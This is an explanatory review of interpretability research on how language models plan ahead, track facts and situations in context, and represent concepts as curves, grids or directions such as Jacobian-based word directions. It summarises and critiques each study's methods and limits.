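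Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, found signs of such long plans in several families of open models. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict attributes of a whole response from the activations at the prompt. The attributes included the response's length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal in a story, and the option the model would choose after explaining its reasons. Every probe did better than chance, even on questions from a different dataset. When asked to estimate the length of their own responses, the models were much less accurate than the probe.

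But many of these attributes can be partly inferred from the prompt. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" calls for a longer answer than a question about a capital city, so a probe that detects the type of question can predict the answer's length without detecting a plan. Dong and colleagues leave open whether these representations influence the response. Hanna and Ameisen found that representations of the animals in stories rarely do.

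### The answer appears at the last step

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed the signal through the whole chain of thought in Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the same 12 tasks. A small trained network used the activation at each token to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens or the total length of the reasoning.

In the parity task, the model has to say whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probe gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.5 until the models had counted the last digit. Immediately afterwards, the probability rose to 0.94 for Qwen3-32B and 0.97 for the smaller model. In another task, the prompt lists the links of either one large ring or two small ones, and the model has to say whether two points are on the same ring. The answer again became decodable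 only once the written reasoning had reached the second point or gone all the way round.

On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens. But these early predictions were less accurate than the answers Qwen3-32B gave without reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early predictions reflect a rough impression of the question rather than a finished plan.

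Parity is a hard test of foresight because the models answer it almost at random without written reasoning. If a model can't compute the answer in one pass, its early activations can't contain it. The parity result therefore shows that the models don't count ahead, but they could still have selected a procedure, just as a person who decides to count the coins in a jar has a plan before knowing the total.

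The other two predictions come closer to testing for a procedure. In the smaller model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy then declined. It held up for longer only on tasks such as parity, where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern. The probe could predict the total length for parity, where that length grows with the length of the sequence, but it did poorly on the ring task, where the total length depends on the distance between the two points. These results suggest a short horizon, although a probe can miss information stored in a form it can't read.

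### A few uncertain tokens

If most of a chain's tokens are routine continuations, an average over all of them will hide changes in uncertainty at the few that matter. Qwen3-32B's chains averaged more than 7,000 tokens. If 100 tokens in a 7,000-token chain are real decisions and the model's uncertainty rises by 1 unit at each, the average over the chain rises by only 100/7,000, or about 0.014.

Xu and colleagues therefore measured uncertainty at only the 100 least certain tokens in each chain. With a measure based on each token's probability, the average AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.72 to 0.78 across eight tasks. With entropy, the average rose from 0.72 to 0.75, but the AUC on one set of mathematics problems fell from 0.92 to 0.70.

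For the smaller model, they selected the five tokens at which the probe was most certain of the final answer. Its certainty at those tokens gave an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for the best average over the whole chain. These tokens were mostly near the end of the chain, while high-entropy tokens were spread throughout it. In both cases, a few tokens can predict whether a chain will succeed. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* gives more direct evidence that single tokens can decide the outcome, because its experiments replaced individual tokens.

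### Paths the model did not take

A good planner also compares alternatives before committing to one. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of such comparison in small transformers they trained from scratch. They compressed all the activations from the prompt into one code from a limited set, and did the same for the final activation at each later token. They then calculated the mutual information between the codes, which measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another. It is 0 bits for unrelated codes, and 1 bit if one code always reveals which of two equally likely values the other has.

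How far ahead the plan reached depended on the task. When the transformer continued sentences from an artificial grammar, the prompt's code shared about five times as much information with the first activation as with the one ten tokens later. Other transformers received a list of links between numbered points and had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. On paths with two intermediate points, the prompt's code shared more information with the second than with the first. The researchers suggest the network may work backwards from the goal, but note that the links may leave less uncertainty about the second point.

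Each of these graphs contained two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. For example, if the network wrote 1, 11, 8, 2, the unused correct path might be 1, 17, 13, 2. On short paths, the prompt's code shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy, and the network solved 92% of the problems. On longer paths, the ratio was 1.45, and the network solved 60% of the problems.

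The network therefore retains information about a correct path that it doesn't write. It may consider both paths before choosing, or the information may be a by-product of working out which points connect the start to the goal. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not change any activations, and they caution that mutual information is not a direct measure of planning.

### A map in place of a search

A network may not need to search if it has already learned a map. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained transformers to memorise the links of a graph, so that the prompt no longer had to list them. Their graphs consist of separate arms that meet at a root. A small one might have three arms:

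- root, A1, A2, A3
- root, B1, B2, B3
- root, C1, C2, C3

The network learns each link separately, such as the one between C2 and C3. It then receives the end of an arm, such as C3, and has to write the path from the root to that point. The first point is the hardest because choosing C1 over A1 and B1 requires identifying which arm C3 is on. Each later point follows from the one before by a single link.

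If the network stores the links in a lookup table and gives each point an unrelated vector, it has to trace the arm back from C3 to C2 to C1. An arm of ten points would take nine lookups. This should be very hard to learn from the first point alone, because a chain with one wrong lookup gets no more credit than a chain that is entirely wrong.

Alternatively, the network can give the points vectors that reflect the whole graph. In simpler embedding models, the vectors tend to follow the leading eigenvectors of a matrix that records which points are linked. These are waves, as they were for the months, and they vary slowly from each point to its neighbours. For the small graph, the first two waves put the root at the centre and the arms 120 degrees apart. The kth point on each arm is at a distance of

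sin(180° × k / 7)

from the centre, which gives 0.43, 0.78 and 0.97. The dot product of C3 and C1 is then 0.97 × 0.43 = 0.42. For C3 and A1 it is 0.42 × cos 120° = −0.21, and the same for B1. To find the first point, the network only has to choose the root's neighbour that is best aligned with C3. Longer arms wouldn't add any steps.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained transformers on graphs with up to 50,000 points and paths of six to ten steps. The networks learned every link, but the researchers gave them the first point of the path for only 75% of the arms. On the remaining arms, the best networks chose the right first point every time. The vectors for the two ends of an arm were more alike than those for the ends of different arms, even in networks that had learned only the links, without being trained to find paths.

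The networks failed to learn the task when the researchers froze the vectors during training. This supports the view that the network needs to arrange the points to find the path. A more direct test of whether the network uses the map would be to move C3's vector to arm A in a trained network and check whether the path then starts with A1.

The researchers can't fully explain why the map forms. In small networks, a lookup table appeared after two training steps, while the map took about 100. For graphs like these, the table needs about as much storage as the map. A shortage of dimensions doesn't explain it either, since maps also formed in networks with more dimensions than points. In the autoencoder, by contrast, the circle of months disappeared once the narrow layer was widened enough.

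A long horizon may depend on having learned the map during training. When the prompt lists the links instead, transformers trained on next-token prediction fail at this task even on tiny graphs, and the models that Xu and colleagues tested had to trace the ring in writing. However, the networks that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained could find short paths from links in the prompt. The evidence for maps comes from artificial graphs, and it is unknown how often a language model can use such a map to plan ordinary text.

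### A curve of near-rhymes

Rhyme may be a place to look for such a map in ordinary language. In a language model, Goodfire found a curve of words that runs from good to poor rhymes for "-ore", with "door" at one end, "car" further along and "wire" at the other end. A sparse autoencoder splits this curve into 23 features, with labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and "Words beginning with 'Sor-'". None of the labels refers to rhyme, and Goodfire argues that the features obscure what the curve represents.

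Judging by the labels, the curve may also partly reflect spelling. If it represents sound, "four" should be much closer to "door", which rhymes with it, than to "sour", which is spelled similarly but doesn't rhyme.

Even a curve that represents sound might represent only the sounds of words the model has already read. To connect the curve to planning, researchers could take couplets whose first line ends in "door" and check whether the activation at the newline, before the second line begins, lies on the curve. They could then move the activation along the curve towards "car" and see whether the second line ends in a word like "far". Gemma-3-27B would be a suitable model because it uses the rhyme information at the newline.

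As with the days of the week, replacing one rhyme with another would not show that the shape of the curve matters. If small movements along the curve led to close rhymes and larger ones to looser rhymes, this would be evidence that the model uses that order. Goodfire steered along the curve for its simulated car but reports no such test for rhymes.

### Reasoning as a trajectory

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) study the path that a model's activations follow over a whole argument. In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, they describe reasoning as a smooth flow whose velocity depends on logic. They wrote out 30 logical arguments on 20 topics and in four languages, and averaged the model's activations over each step. The velocity is the difference between the averages for consecutive steps. The curvature is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle through three consecutive averages, so the curvature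 is zero if the three averages lie on a straight line.

The table shows how similar the paths were in Qwen3 0.6B when two texts shared their logic, topic or language. The last two columns come from a baseline in which the researchers shuffled the steps of each argument.

| Shared property | Position | Velocity | Curvature | Velocity, shuffled | Curvature, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
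| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Language most affects where the activations are, and logic most affects how they move. Larger models gave similar results. The shuffled baseline shows that the order of the steps matters, but it doesn't isolate logic, because shuffling also disrupts other patterns that two versions of the same argument may share. They may have an assumption, a condition and a conclusion in the same places, with similar connecting words and sentence lengths. Invalid arguments with the same sentence forms would be a better control.

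The smoothness of the flow is an assumption that the results can't confirm, since a smooth curve can pass through any finite series of points. The models were also given the arguments rather than generating them, so the results describe how a model represents an argument in its input. They don't show that the path controls what the model would write next.

In *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) estimated how many dimensions such paths occupy while a model writes. The number fell from layer to layer, often to below ten. The vectors for the model's vocabulary varied in nearly all the available dimensions, but they represent thousands of unrelated words, while consecutive activations in a response share most of their context. Even a random walk can appear to occupy only a few dimensions. Activations from text that involves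 no reasoning would be a more informative baseline.

Fewer dimensions didn't reliably mean better reasoning either. Ma and colleagues combined the number of dimensions with two other measures into a score whose rank correlation with benchmark results was above 0.9 across models. The models differ in many ways, including their training, so this correlation doesn't show that the shape of the path makes reasoning succeed.

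Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) examined individual reasoning steps in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Ministral 3 8B nested expressions such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)", which it solved one part at a time. For each part, they projected the model's activations onto a few random dimensions and measured how easily a flat boundary could separate activations from expressions where that part was true from those where it was false.

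The groups became easy to separate just before the model wrote the result for that part. They then became entangled, and separated again when the model needed the result for a larger part of the expression. A trained probe could still read the result with over 90% accuracy while the model worked on the next two parts. Chun and colleagues interpret this as the difference between storing a value and having it ready for use. The pattern also appeared in two other models, and in a task where Ministral had to decide from a written description whether a person met a list of conditions.

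The first separation is unsurprising, because the model is about to write "True" or "False" and its activations have to distinguish the two. The second could have a similar cause if the model is about to repeat the earlier result. To rule this out, the researchers told the model to write asterisks in place of its working, and the second separation still occurred.

Part of it may still come from the new result the model is about to write. With "and" or "or", a part of the expression has the same value as the whole in three of the four cases, so separating the values of the whole also partly separates those of its parts. This can't explain all of it, since the model used different directions for the left and right parts, and these directions stayed much the same from one step to the next. The asterisks changed the prompt rather than the activations, so it is unknown whether the model would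 make mistakes if the earlier results stayed entangled when it needed them.

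## How do models hold on to what the context has established?

Chun and colleagues studied how a model keeps the results of its own reasoning until it needs them. A model also has to keep track of information in the text it reads. If Anna has the key on the first page of a story, the model may need that fact ten pages later. It may also have to adapt the concepts it learned in training, since "apple" can be a fruit in one text and a square on a game board in another.

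A transformer could keep track of what the context has established by carrying a running summary from token to token. It could also leave each fact at the tokens where it appeared and use attention to retrieve it when it is needed later. Because activations at earlier positions stay fixed and available to attention, the model may not need a running summary. Finding a fact with a probe at a late token doesn't show which method the model used.

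### Swapping what two people have

Consider "Anna has the key. Ben has the map." Representing the names and objects isn't enough to answer questions about them, because the same words appear in "Anna has the map. Ben has the key." The model also needs something that ties each object to its owner. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that it adds a binding vector to the activation at each word:

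Anna: f(Anna) + p₁, key: f(key) + o₁

Ben: f(Ben) + p₂, map: f(map) + o₂

Here f is the word's own representation, p₁ matches o₁, and p₂ matches o₂. The model identifies what Anna has by selecting the object whose binding vector matches hers.

If we swap o₁ and o₂ and change nothing else, the map will carry the vector that matches Anna's, so the model should answer that Anna has the map, even though she still has the key in the text. If we also swap p₁ and p₂, Anna's vector will match the key's again, and the model should again answer that she has the key.

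Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA 30B with sentences that place two people in the capitals of two countries. They estimated the difference between the binding vectors by averaging over 500 samples. Without a swap, the model answered at least 99% of the questions correctly. Swapping either the countries' vectors or the people's vectors reduced accuracy to between 0 and 3%, and swapping both restored it to between 97 and 99%. Random vectors of the same length barely changed accuracy.

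Distances between binding vectors also matter. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the researchers erased the binding vectors and added new ones chosen from a plane. The model did little better than guess when the vectors for the two pairs were close together, but it was usually right when they were far apart, even with combinations the researchers had made up. The vectors also carried over between tasks. On a three-person version of the task, vectors taken from prompts about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for the task's own vectors and 31% for random directions. But one question-answering format relied on a different mechanism.

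### Looking back for the answer

Binding vectors leave open how the model gets from a question to an answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. According to the researchers, it proceeds as follows:

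1. At each name and object, it records whether that character or object came first or second in the story (layers 20 to 34).
2. It copies these order labels to the drink, so "coffee" is marked as belonging to the second character and the second object (layers 33 to 38).
3. The question brings copies of the labels for Carla and the cup to the final token. Attention matches them with the labels at "coffee" and retrieves another label, "second drink" (by layer 34).
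4. The final token holds this label until a second match retrieves the word "coffee" itself (layers 52 to 56).

Prakash and colleagues call each match a lookback. The copy at the later token is the pointer, the copy at the earlier token is the address, and the information stored beside the address is the payload.

Until layer 52, the final token contains only a reference to a drink, and the drink's name is still at the token where it appeared in the story. The researchers showed this by patching in activations from a second story, which had new drinks and the characters in reverse order. The correct answer to the second story was "tea", the first drink it mentioned. When they patched the final token after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they patched it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories but was the first drink in the original.

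A further lookback handles who can see whom. If the story states that Carla can't observe Bob, the correct answer to what she believes is in his bottle is "unknown". If it states that she can, the model has to add his action to what she knows. In layers 10 to 23, patching the sentence about visibility was enough to change the answer, and after layer 31 patching the question was enough. In the layers between, changing the answer required patching both, as expected if a pointer and an address have to match.

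### Facts in order of mention

Who has what has no natural order, but the text does mention the facts in an order, and models appear to use it. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, proposes that after a question about the pth fact in a list, the activation at the last token of the prompt is approximately

h ≈ c + a_p

where c depends on the text and a_p is an address that every text shares. Changing the question from Anna to Ben should then move the activation by a₂ − a₁. If Ben's sentence comes first, the same change of question should move it by a₁ − a₂, in exactly the opposite direction. If the model instead found facts by name, reversing the sentences would make no difference. The measured cosine similarity between the two movements was −0.93 in Qwen2.5-7B, −0.82 in Gemma-3-4B and −0.85 in Llama-3.1-8B.

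Zhou averaged the movement between two addresses over many lists to get an ordinal vector, then added it to a question about a new list of four facts with different names and foods. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched to the intended fact.

| Change to the activation | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal vector | 84.1 | 53.9 | 36.2 |
| Random vector of the same length | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
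| Activation from actually asking about the intended fact | 96.9 | 96.4 | 91.9 |

The model counts facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. On lists like this, an ordinal vector chosen by the order of facts worked 65% of the time in Qwen, while one chosen by the order of names never worked. The vector chosen by the order of facts worked only 34% of the time in Gemma and 12% in Llama, so the account fits Qwen much better than the other two.

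Replacing the whole activation with one from another list gave similar results. The model usually answered with the food from its own list at the position the other question had asked about. In later layers the activation starts to carry the answer itself. In one case Gemma answered "baked apple crumble", with the first word from the other list and the rest from its own.

Facts can also differ in the relation they express, as when a table was made in one country and designed in another. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, describe a grid whose two axes give the order in which entities and relations are mentioned. Their plots of Llama-3-8B's activations look like grids, but they chose the axes by fitting directions that predict these two positions in the order, so any successful fit would produce a similar picture.

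Their interventions are better evidence. They moved the activation at an answer word, such as "Berlin", to points across the plane. The model's logit for "Berlin" was highest when the activation was in its original cell and fell smoothly as the activation moved away. Strong perturbations in the plane reduced accuracy, while perturbations in a random subspace had little or no effect.

### When there are many facts

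Addressing by order works less well in long lists. Zhou found that, in lists of up to eight facts, later addresses lie closer together, and ordinal vectors reached an address less reliably when another was close to it. The first fact was the easiest to reach.

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) examined how models compensate, testing nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on pairs of prompts in which different ways of finding a fact lead to different answers. For example, the first prompt might list "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". In the second prompt's list, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers patched the final token's activation from the second prompt into the first, just before the model retrieved its answer.

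| Mechanism | What the patched activation refers to | Answer from the original list |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second fact | jam |
| Lexical | The fact about Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | pie |

In a list of 20 facts, the positional mechanism dominated at both ends but explained only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from facts near the right position, as if the model had located it only approximately. In the middle, the model relied more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms, which are more precise.

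A formula combining all three mechanisms predicted the model's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that always picks the fact at the exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every fact as equally likely. Letting the positional signal spread to nearby facts, without adding the other two mechanisms, raised the score to between 0.69 and 0.84. Order of mention therefore explains the model's answers well for short lists but only partly for long ones. The lexical mechanism depends little on order or distance because it only has to match a name.

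### Words on a grid

Adapting concepts to a situation is a different problem, because the model already has a representation of a word such as "apple" before it reads the prompt. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B with random walks on this grid, in which each word was adjacent on the grid to the one before it. They then averaged the model's activations for each word over the latest 50 tokens.

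After 200 tokens, a PCA plot of these averages showed little order. After 1,400, the words formed the grid. The model never moves its old activations, so the rearrangement consists of new occurrences of "apple" getting different activations from earlier ones. To measure it, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

where A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise, and h_i is the average activation for word i. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting valid next words.

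A simple mixture of neighbouring words' vectors could explain the rearrangement, though the researchers thought that copying previously seen neighbours would not. If ten words on a ring start with perpendicular vectors, and each word's vector then has the average of its two neighbours' vectors added to it, the similarities form a circulant matrix, as they did for the months. PCA then recovers the ring with about 60% of the variance in two dimensions. A model that uses attention to fetch a word's earlier neighbours, in order to predict the next word, would produce this mixture as a by-product, and a longer prompt would give it more neighbours to fetch.

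In a preliminary test, changing the rearranged activations along their main components affected the model's ability to choose valid neighbours, which suggests that the model uses them. But this would also happen if those components held a list of candidates for the next word rather than a map.

When the researchers arranged the days of the week in a scrambled order around a new ring, the ordinary weekly circle remained in the first two principal components and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still followed the new order, so the new ring mattered more for the task even though the weekly circle accounted for more variance.

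### Straighter paths

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, looked at the path from one token's activation to the next. If v_k is the step from token k to token k + 1, the curvature is the angle between consecutive steps,

arccos( v_k · v_{k+1} / (‖v_k‖ ‖v_{k+1}‖) )

and an angle of zero means a straight line. The idea behind the measure is that a model can predict the next point on a straight path by extending it.

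In Gemma-2-27B, the path that the model's internal representations follow through ordinary text became straighter in the middle layers, and shuffling the words reduced the effect. When the input was a sequence of words produced by walking over a grid of 36 words, the paths also became straighter as the context grew. Average straightness correlated at 0.99 with the logits for valid next words, but this was calculated across only five context lengths, and two quantities that both rise with context will nearly always correlate strongly over so few points.

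A path can also get straighter and still bend sharply. If successive activations are perpendicular and equally long, the angle between steps is 120 degrees, because each step away from a point partly reverses the step towards it. If neighbours instead have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and tokens two apart 0.25, the angle falls to 104 degrees. So paths can get straighter just because neighbouring activations become more alike than those two tokens apart, even if the model never extends a line.

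The pattern didn't hold for prompts made of worked examples, such as countries followed by their capitals. In these prompts, paths became straighter where the template repeated, and straightness was unrelated to whether the model could solve the task. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different strategies for different kinds of context. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that curvature over recent tokens also correlates with the entropy of the next-token prediction in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B.

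### Different contexts, different shapes

Context moves different concepts in different directions, so a single vector describes little of its effect. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared a neutral prompt with prompts that drew attention to, for example, a word's sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. Across 23 models and about 1,000 words, the main direction of movement explained only 7 to 15% of the variance. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, though these correlations were modest, mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 in size. The movements in one model helped to predict those in another, so they aren't just noise. But the prompts were single sentences, so the study doesn't show what happens to a concept over a long text.

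The question a model is asked can also change which shape best fits its activations. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) gave models the same kinds of sentences about dated events, but with different endings. When the model had to say who did something first, a circle fitted the dates best. When it had to say who did it in a particular season, four clusters fitted better. Adding noise to the fitted subspaces impaired the answers, while adding the same noise to random subspaces had little effect. A transformer computes the activation at a date before it reaches the question, so any shape that depends on the question must form at later tokens, from information that attention retrieves from earlier ones.

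Stories are a more natural example of a changing situation. In *Meandering on Manifolds*, Goodfire asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate six emotions from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a short story. Separately, without asking about emotion, Goodfire recorded the activation at the end of each sentence and fitted a curved surface to these activations. As the mood of a story changed, its activations traced a path over the surface. Goodfire suggests that each point on the path may be a belief state about the kind of story the model is reading.

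This is evidence that the mood can be decoded and has some structure, but Goodfire reports no interventions, and the path may reflect only the latest sentence. To test whether the model maintains a mood, one could end a cheerful story and a sad one with the same neutral sentence and compare the activations there. Blocking attention from that sentence to the earlier ones in only the later layers would then show whether the model had already carried the mood into the final sentence or was still retrieving it from the story.

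### Noticing that the rules have changed

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) studied a situation that is never stated in the text. On each trial, the model sees one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "zir", and has to choose left or right. Occasionally, the correct response for all four words reverses without warning. A model that infers the reversal can get the other three words right after a single mistake, whereas one that learns each word separately has to make a new mistake on each.

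The 11 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, showed this inference in only 16% of sessions, less often than people did. Zeng and Wang compared those sessions with the rest using a cross-condition test. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two sets of rules using activations for two of the words, say "baf" and "teq", and then tested it on the other two. An ordinary probe could succeed by learning a different signal for each word, but this test requires a direction that represents the reversal of the rules regardless of the word.

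In the higher layers, accuracy on this test was 0.92 in sessions where the model made the inference and 0.81 in the others. Ordinary decoding was also more accurate in those sessions, at 0.92 compared with 0.84, so most of the difference comes from the rules being easier to decode in general. About 2 percentage points are specific to generalising across words. Larger models made the inference more often and tended to have clearer representations of the rules, so model size may account for part of the difference.

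The researchers then trained the models to make the direction for the rules more consistent across conditions, without training them to predict the task sequences. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16% to 43%. Accuracy on the first inference trial rose by 5 percentage points when this training constrained only the lower layers, compared with 21 for the higher layers. This is good evidence that the higher-layer representation affects behaviour. But the training used labels for which rules were in force, so the improvement may have come from the models learning to notice the rules rather than from the geometry itself. Ordinary training on the task worked better, raising the share of sessions with inference to 76%.

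The model also doesn't need to carry the current rules from trial to trial, because the prompt contains every earlier trial with its correct response, and the last one is enough to identify the rules if the model has learned both sets. The rules were already easy to decode before the next word appeared, with cross-condition accuracy of about 0.93 in sessions with inference and 0.90 in the others. The model could have maintained the rules from earlier trials, or it could have worked them out again from the line it had just read.

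### Very long contexts

An activation stays the same however much text follows it, so a stored fact can't fade the way a human memory does. Retrieval can get worse, though, because attention has to select among more positions. A running summary could also drift if the model repeatedly builds it from earlier versions.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested retrieval in longer texts by inserting filler sentences between the facts, with up to 500 tokens between one fact and the next and 10,000 in total. Gemma-2-2B still used much the same mixture of mechanisms when the filler made the text ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise. At 10,000 tokens, positional information had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first fact. The researchers suggest that this may explain why models often miss information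 in the middle of long documents. But Gemma 2 was designed for contexts of 8,192 tokens, so some of the decline may come from exceeding that limit.

There is less evidence about drift in the representation of a whole situation. Park and colleagues plotted walks of 1,400 tokens, Hosseini and colleagues used walks of at most 2,048 tokens, and Goodfire used short stories. In all three, the structure became clearer or changed with the text, but a novel is about a hundred times as long as these texts.

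## Would directions or single neurons explain the same behaviour?

The experiments that changed a model's planned rhyme added a direction and used no curve. Researchers first identified even the character count in Claude as ten separate features. The curves may be only a convenient way to plot directions or single neurons, if those can explain everything a model does.

### A direction for every word

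Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found one direction for each token in a model's vocabulary, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how a tiny change to an activation in layer ℓ affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. A Jacobian is the matrix of such effects, with one entry for each pair of an input number and an output number. They averaged it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

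J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

If moving an activation in some direction raises the logit of "spider" by 0.2 per unit in one prompt and 0.4 in another, the average effect is 0.3. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and keeps the model's general tendency to say the word, now or later. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that converts final activations into logits gives a vector for each token, called its J-lens vector.

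There are more tokens than dimensions, so a sum of enough J-lens vectors could produce any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of positively weighted sums of a few of these vectors, usually at most 25, which is about how many are active above chance at one token. The J-space explains no more than 10% of the variance in the activations, and it carries meaningful content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

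One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the J-lens vector for "spider" is among the most active, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers swapped the activation's coordinates for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The same kind of swap worked on 70% of 50 two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5 and on 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. A swap also changed a planned rhyme from "fight" to "light", and the word before it changed too.

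To test whether directions outside the J-space might work just as well, the researchers built a second representation of each intermediate concept from average activations. Only 10 to 15% of its variance lay in the J-space. Swapping that part alone changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the rest changed it on 28%. When they swapped the rest but held the J-space coordinates at their original values, the answer changed on 6%.

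This result is a reason for caution about the geometric view. PCA plots show the directions with the most variance, but in this experiment most of the variance had little effect on the answer. A clear shape in the leading components could therefore belong to the part of an activation that matters least for a given task.

### What the J-space does not control

To test what the J-space is needed for, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token in a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to produce, so that the test would affect its reasoning more than its output. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding an answer in a passage were nearly unaffected, and so were most next-token predictions on ordinary text.

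Translations, summaries and sonnets became much worse, falling below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5. The model still wrote fluently but used less of what it had inferred from the context. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its working, presumably because the written steps replaced some of the intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise hold.

The character count can be compared most directly with a curve. While the model continued a passage wrapped at a fixed width, no numbers appeared among the active J-lens vectors, and replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". The same replacement changed that answer to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the number, the replacement changed "F" to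 "S". Results were similar across 11 passages.

The model holds the count in a form it uses to break lines, and it can also convert the count into number words to answer questions. The word directions explain the answers but not the line breaks. The study did not examine whether the model reads the number words from the curve, but that would be a natural way to connect the two forms.

In another test, a direction was present in two tasks but affected the model's behaviour in only one. Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage and either named a famous author in the passage's language or continued the passage. The "Spanish" direction was active in both tasks, and the language was equally decodable. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" made the model name Victor Hugo as the author, but it still continued the passage in Spanish.

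### A replication in Qwen

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), outside researchers invited by Anthropic discuss the study's comparison with a theory of human consciousness, in which a "global workspace" makes selected information available to the rest of the brain. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see close parallels but note that a transformer lacks the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain. Butlin and three co-authors point out that influencing many later computations is different from connecting separate specialised modules, and the study does not show that Claude has such modules.

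Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues that any model solving a problem in several internal steps must store the intermediate results somewhere. If many parts of the model read and write the same concept, a consistent direction for it is useful. On this view, the J-lens approximates this working memory, which need not consist of words.

Nanda and two students repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. Tests with multilingual text and misspelled words gave similar results, and swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported thinking about. The tests with poetry and arithmetic failed. On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept.

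A simpler possible explanation for this last result is that the directions for "France" and "Paris" share a component for anything French. Swapping "France" for "China" would then also move the answer towards "Beijing", even if the model never computed the country as an intermediate step. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation, but the evidence from Qwen doesn't rule it out. Nanda suggests that the failures may come from easy questions, a weaker model or mistakes in the replication, and still finds the case for a working memory convincing.

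Others can now try the method on 36 open models using ready-made lenses from Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, though its developers noticed that swaps in smaller models easily go too far. In *J-space, open models*, Elie had an AI agent run most of a series of experiments on how long a small change to an activation affects the output. In texts of 4,096 tokens, the effect faded steadily with distance, without levelling off. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that the J-space doesn't hold a concept unchanged over a long context, though a model can still retrieve the concept through attention.

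The method also leaves out how concepts relate to each other. A list of active vectors might include "Anna", "Ben", "key" and "map" without showing who has what. Concepts that need several tokens are hard to find, and the researchers can't interpret some lists.

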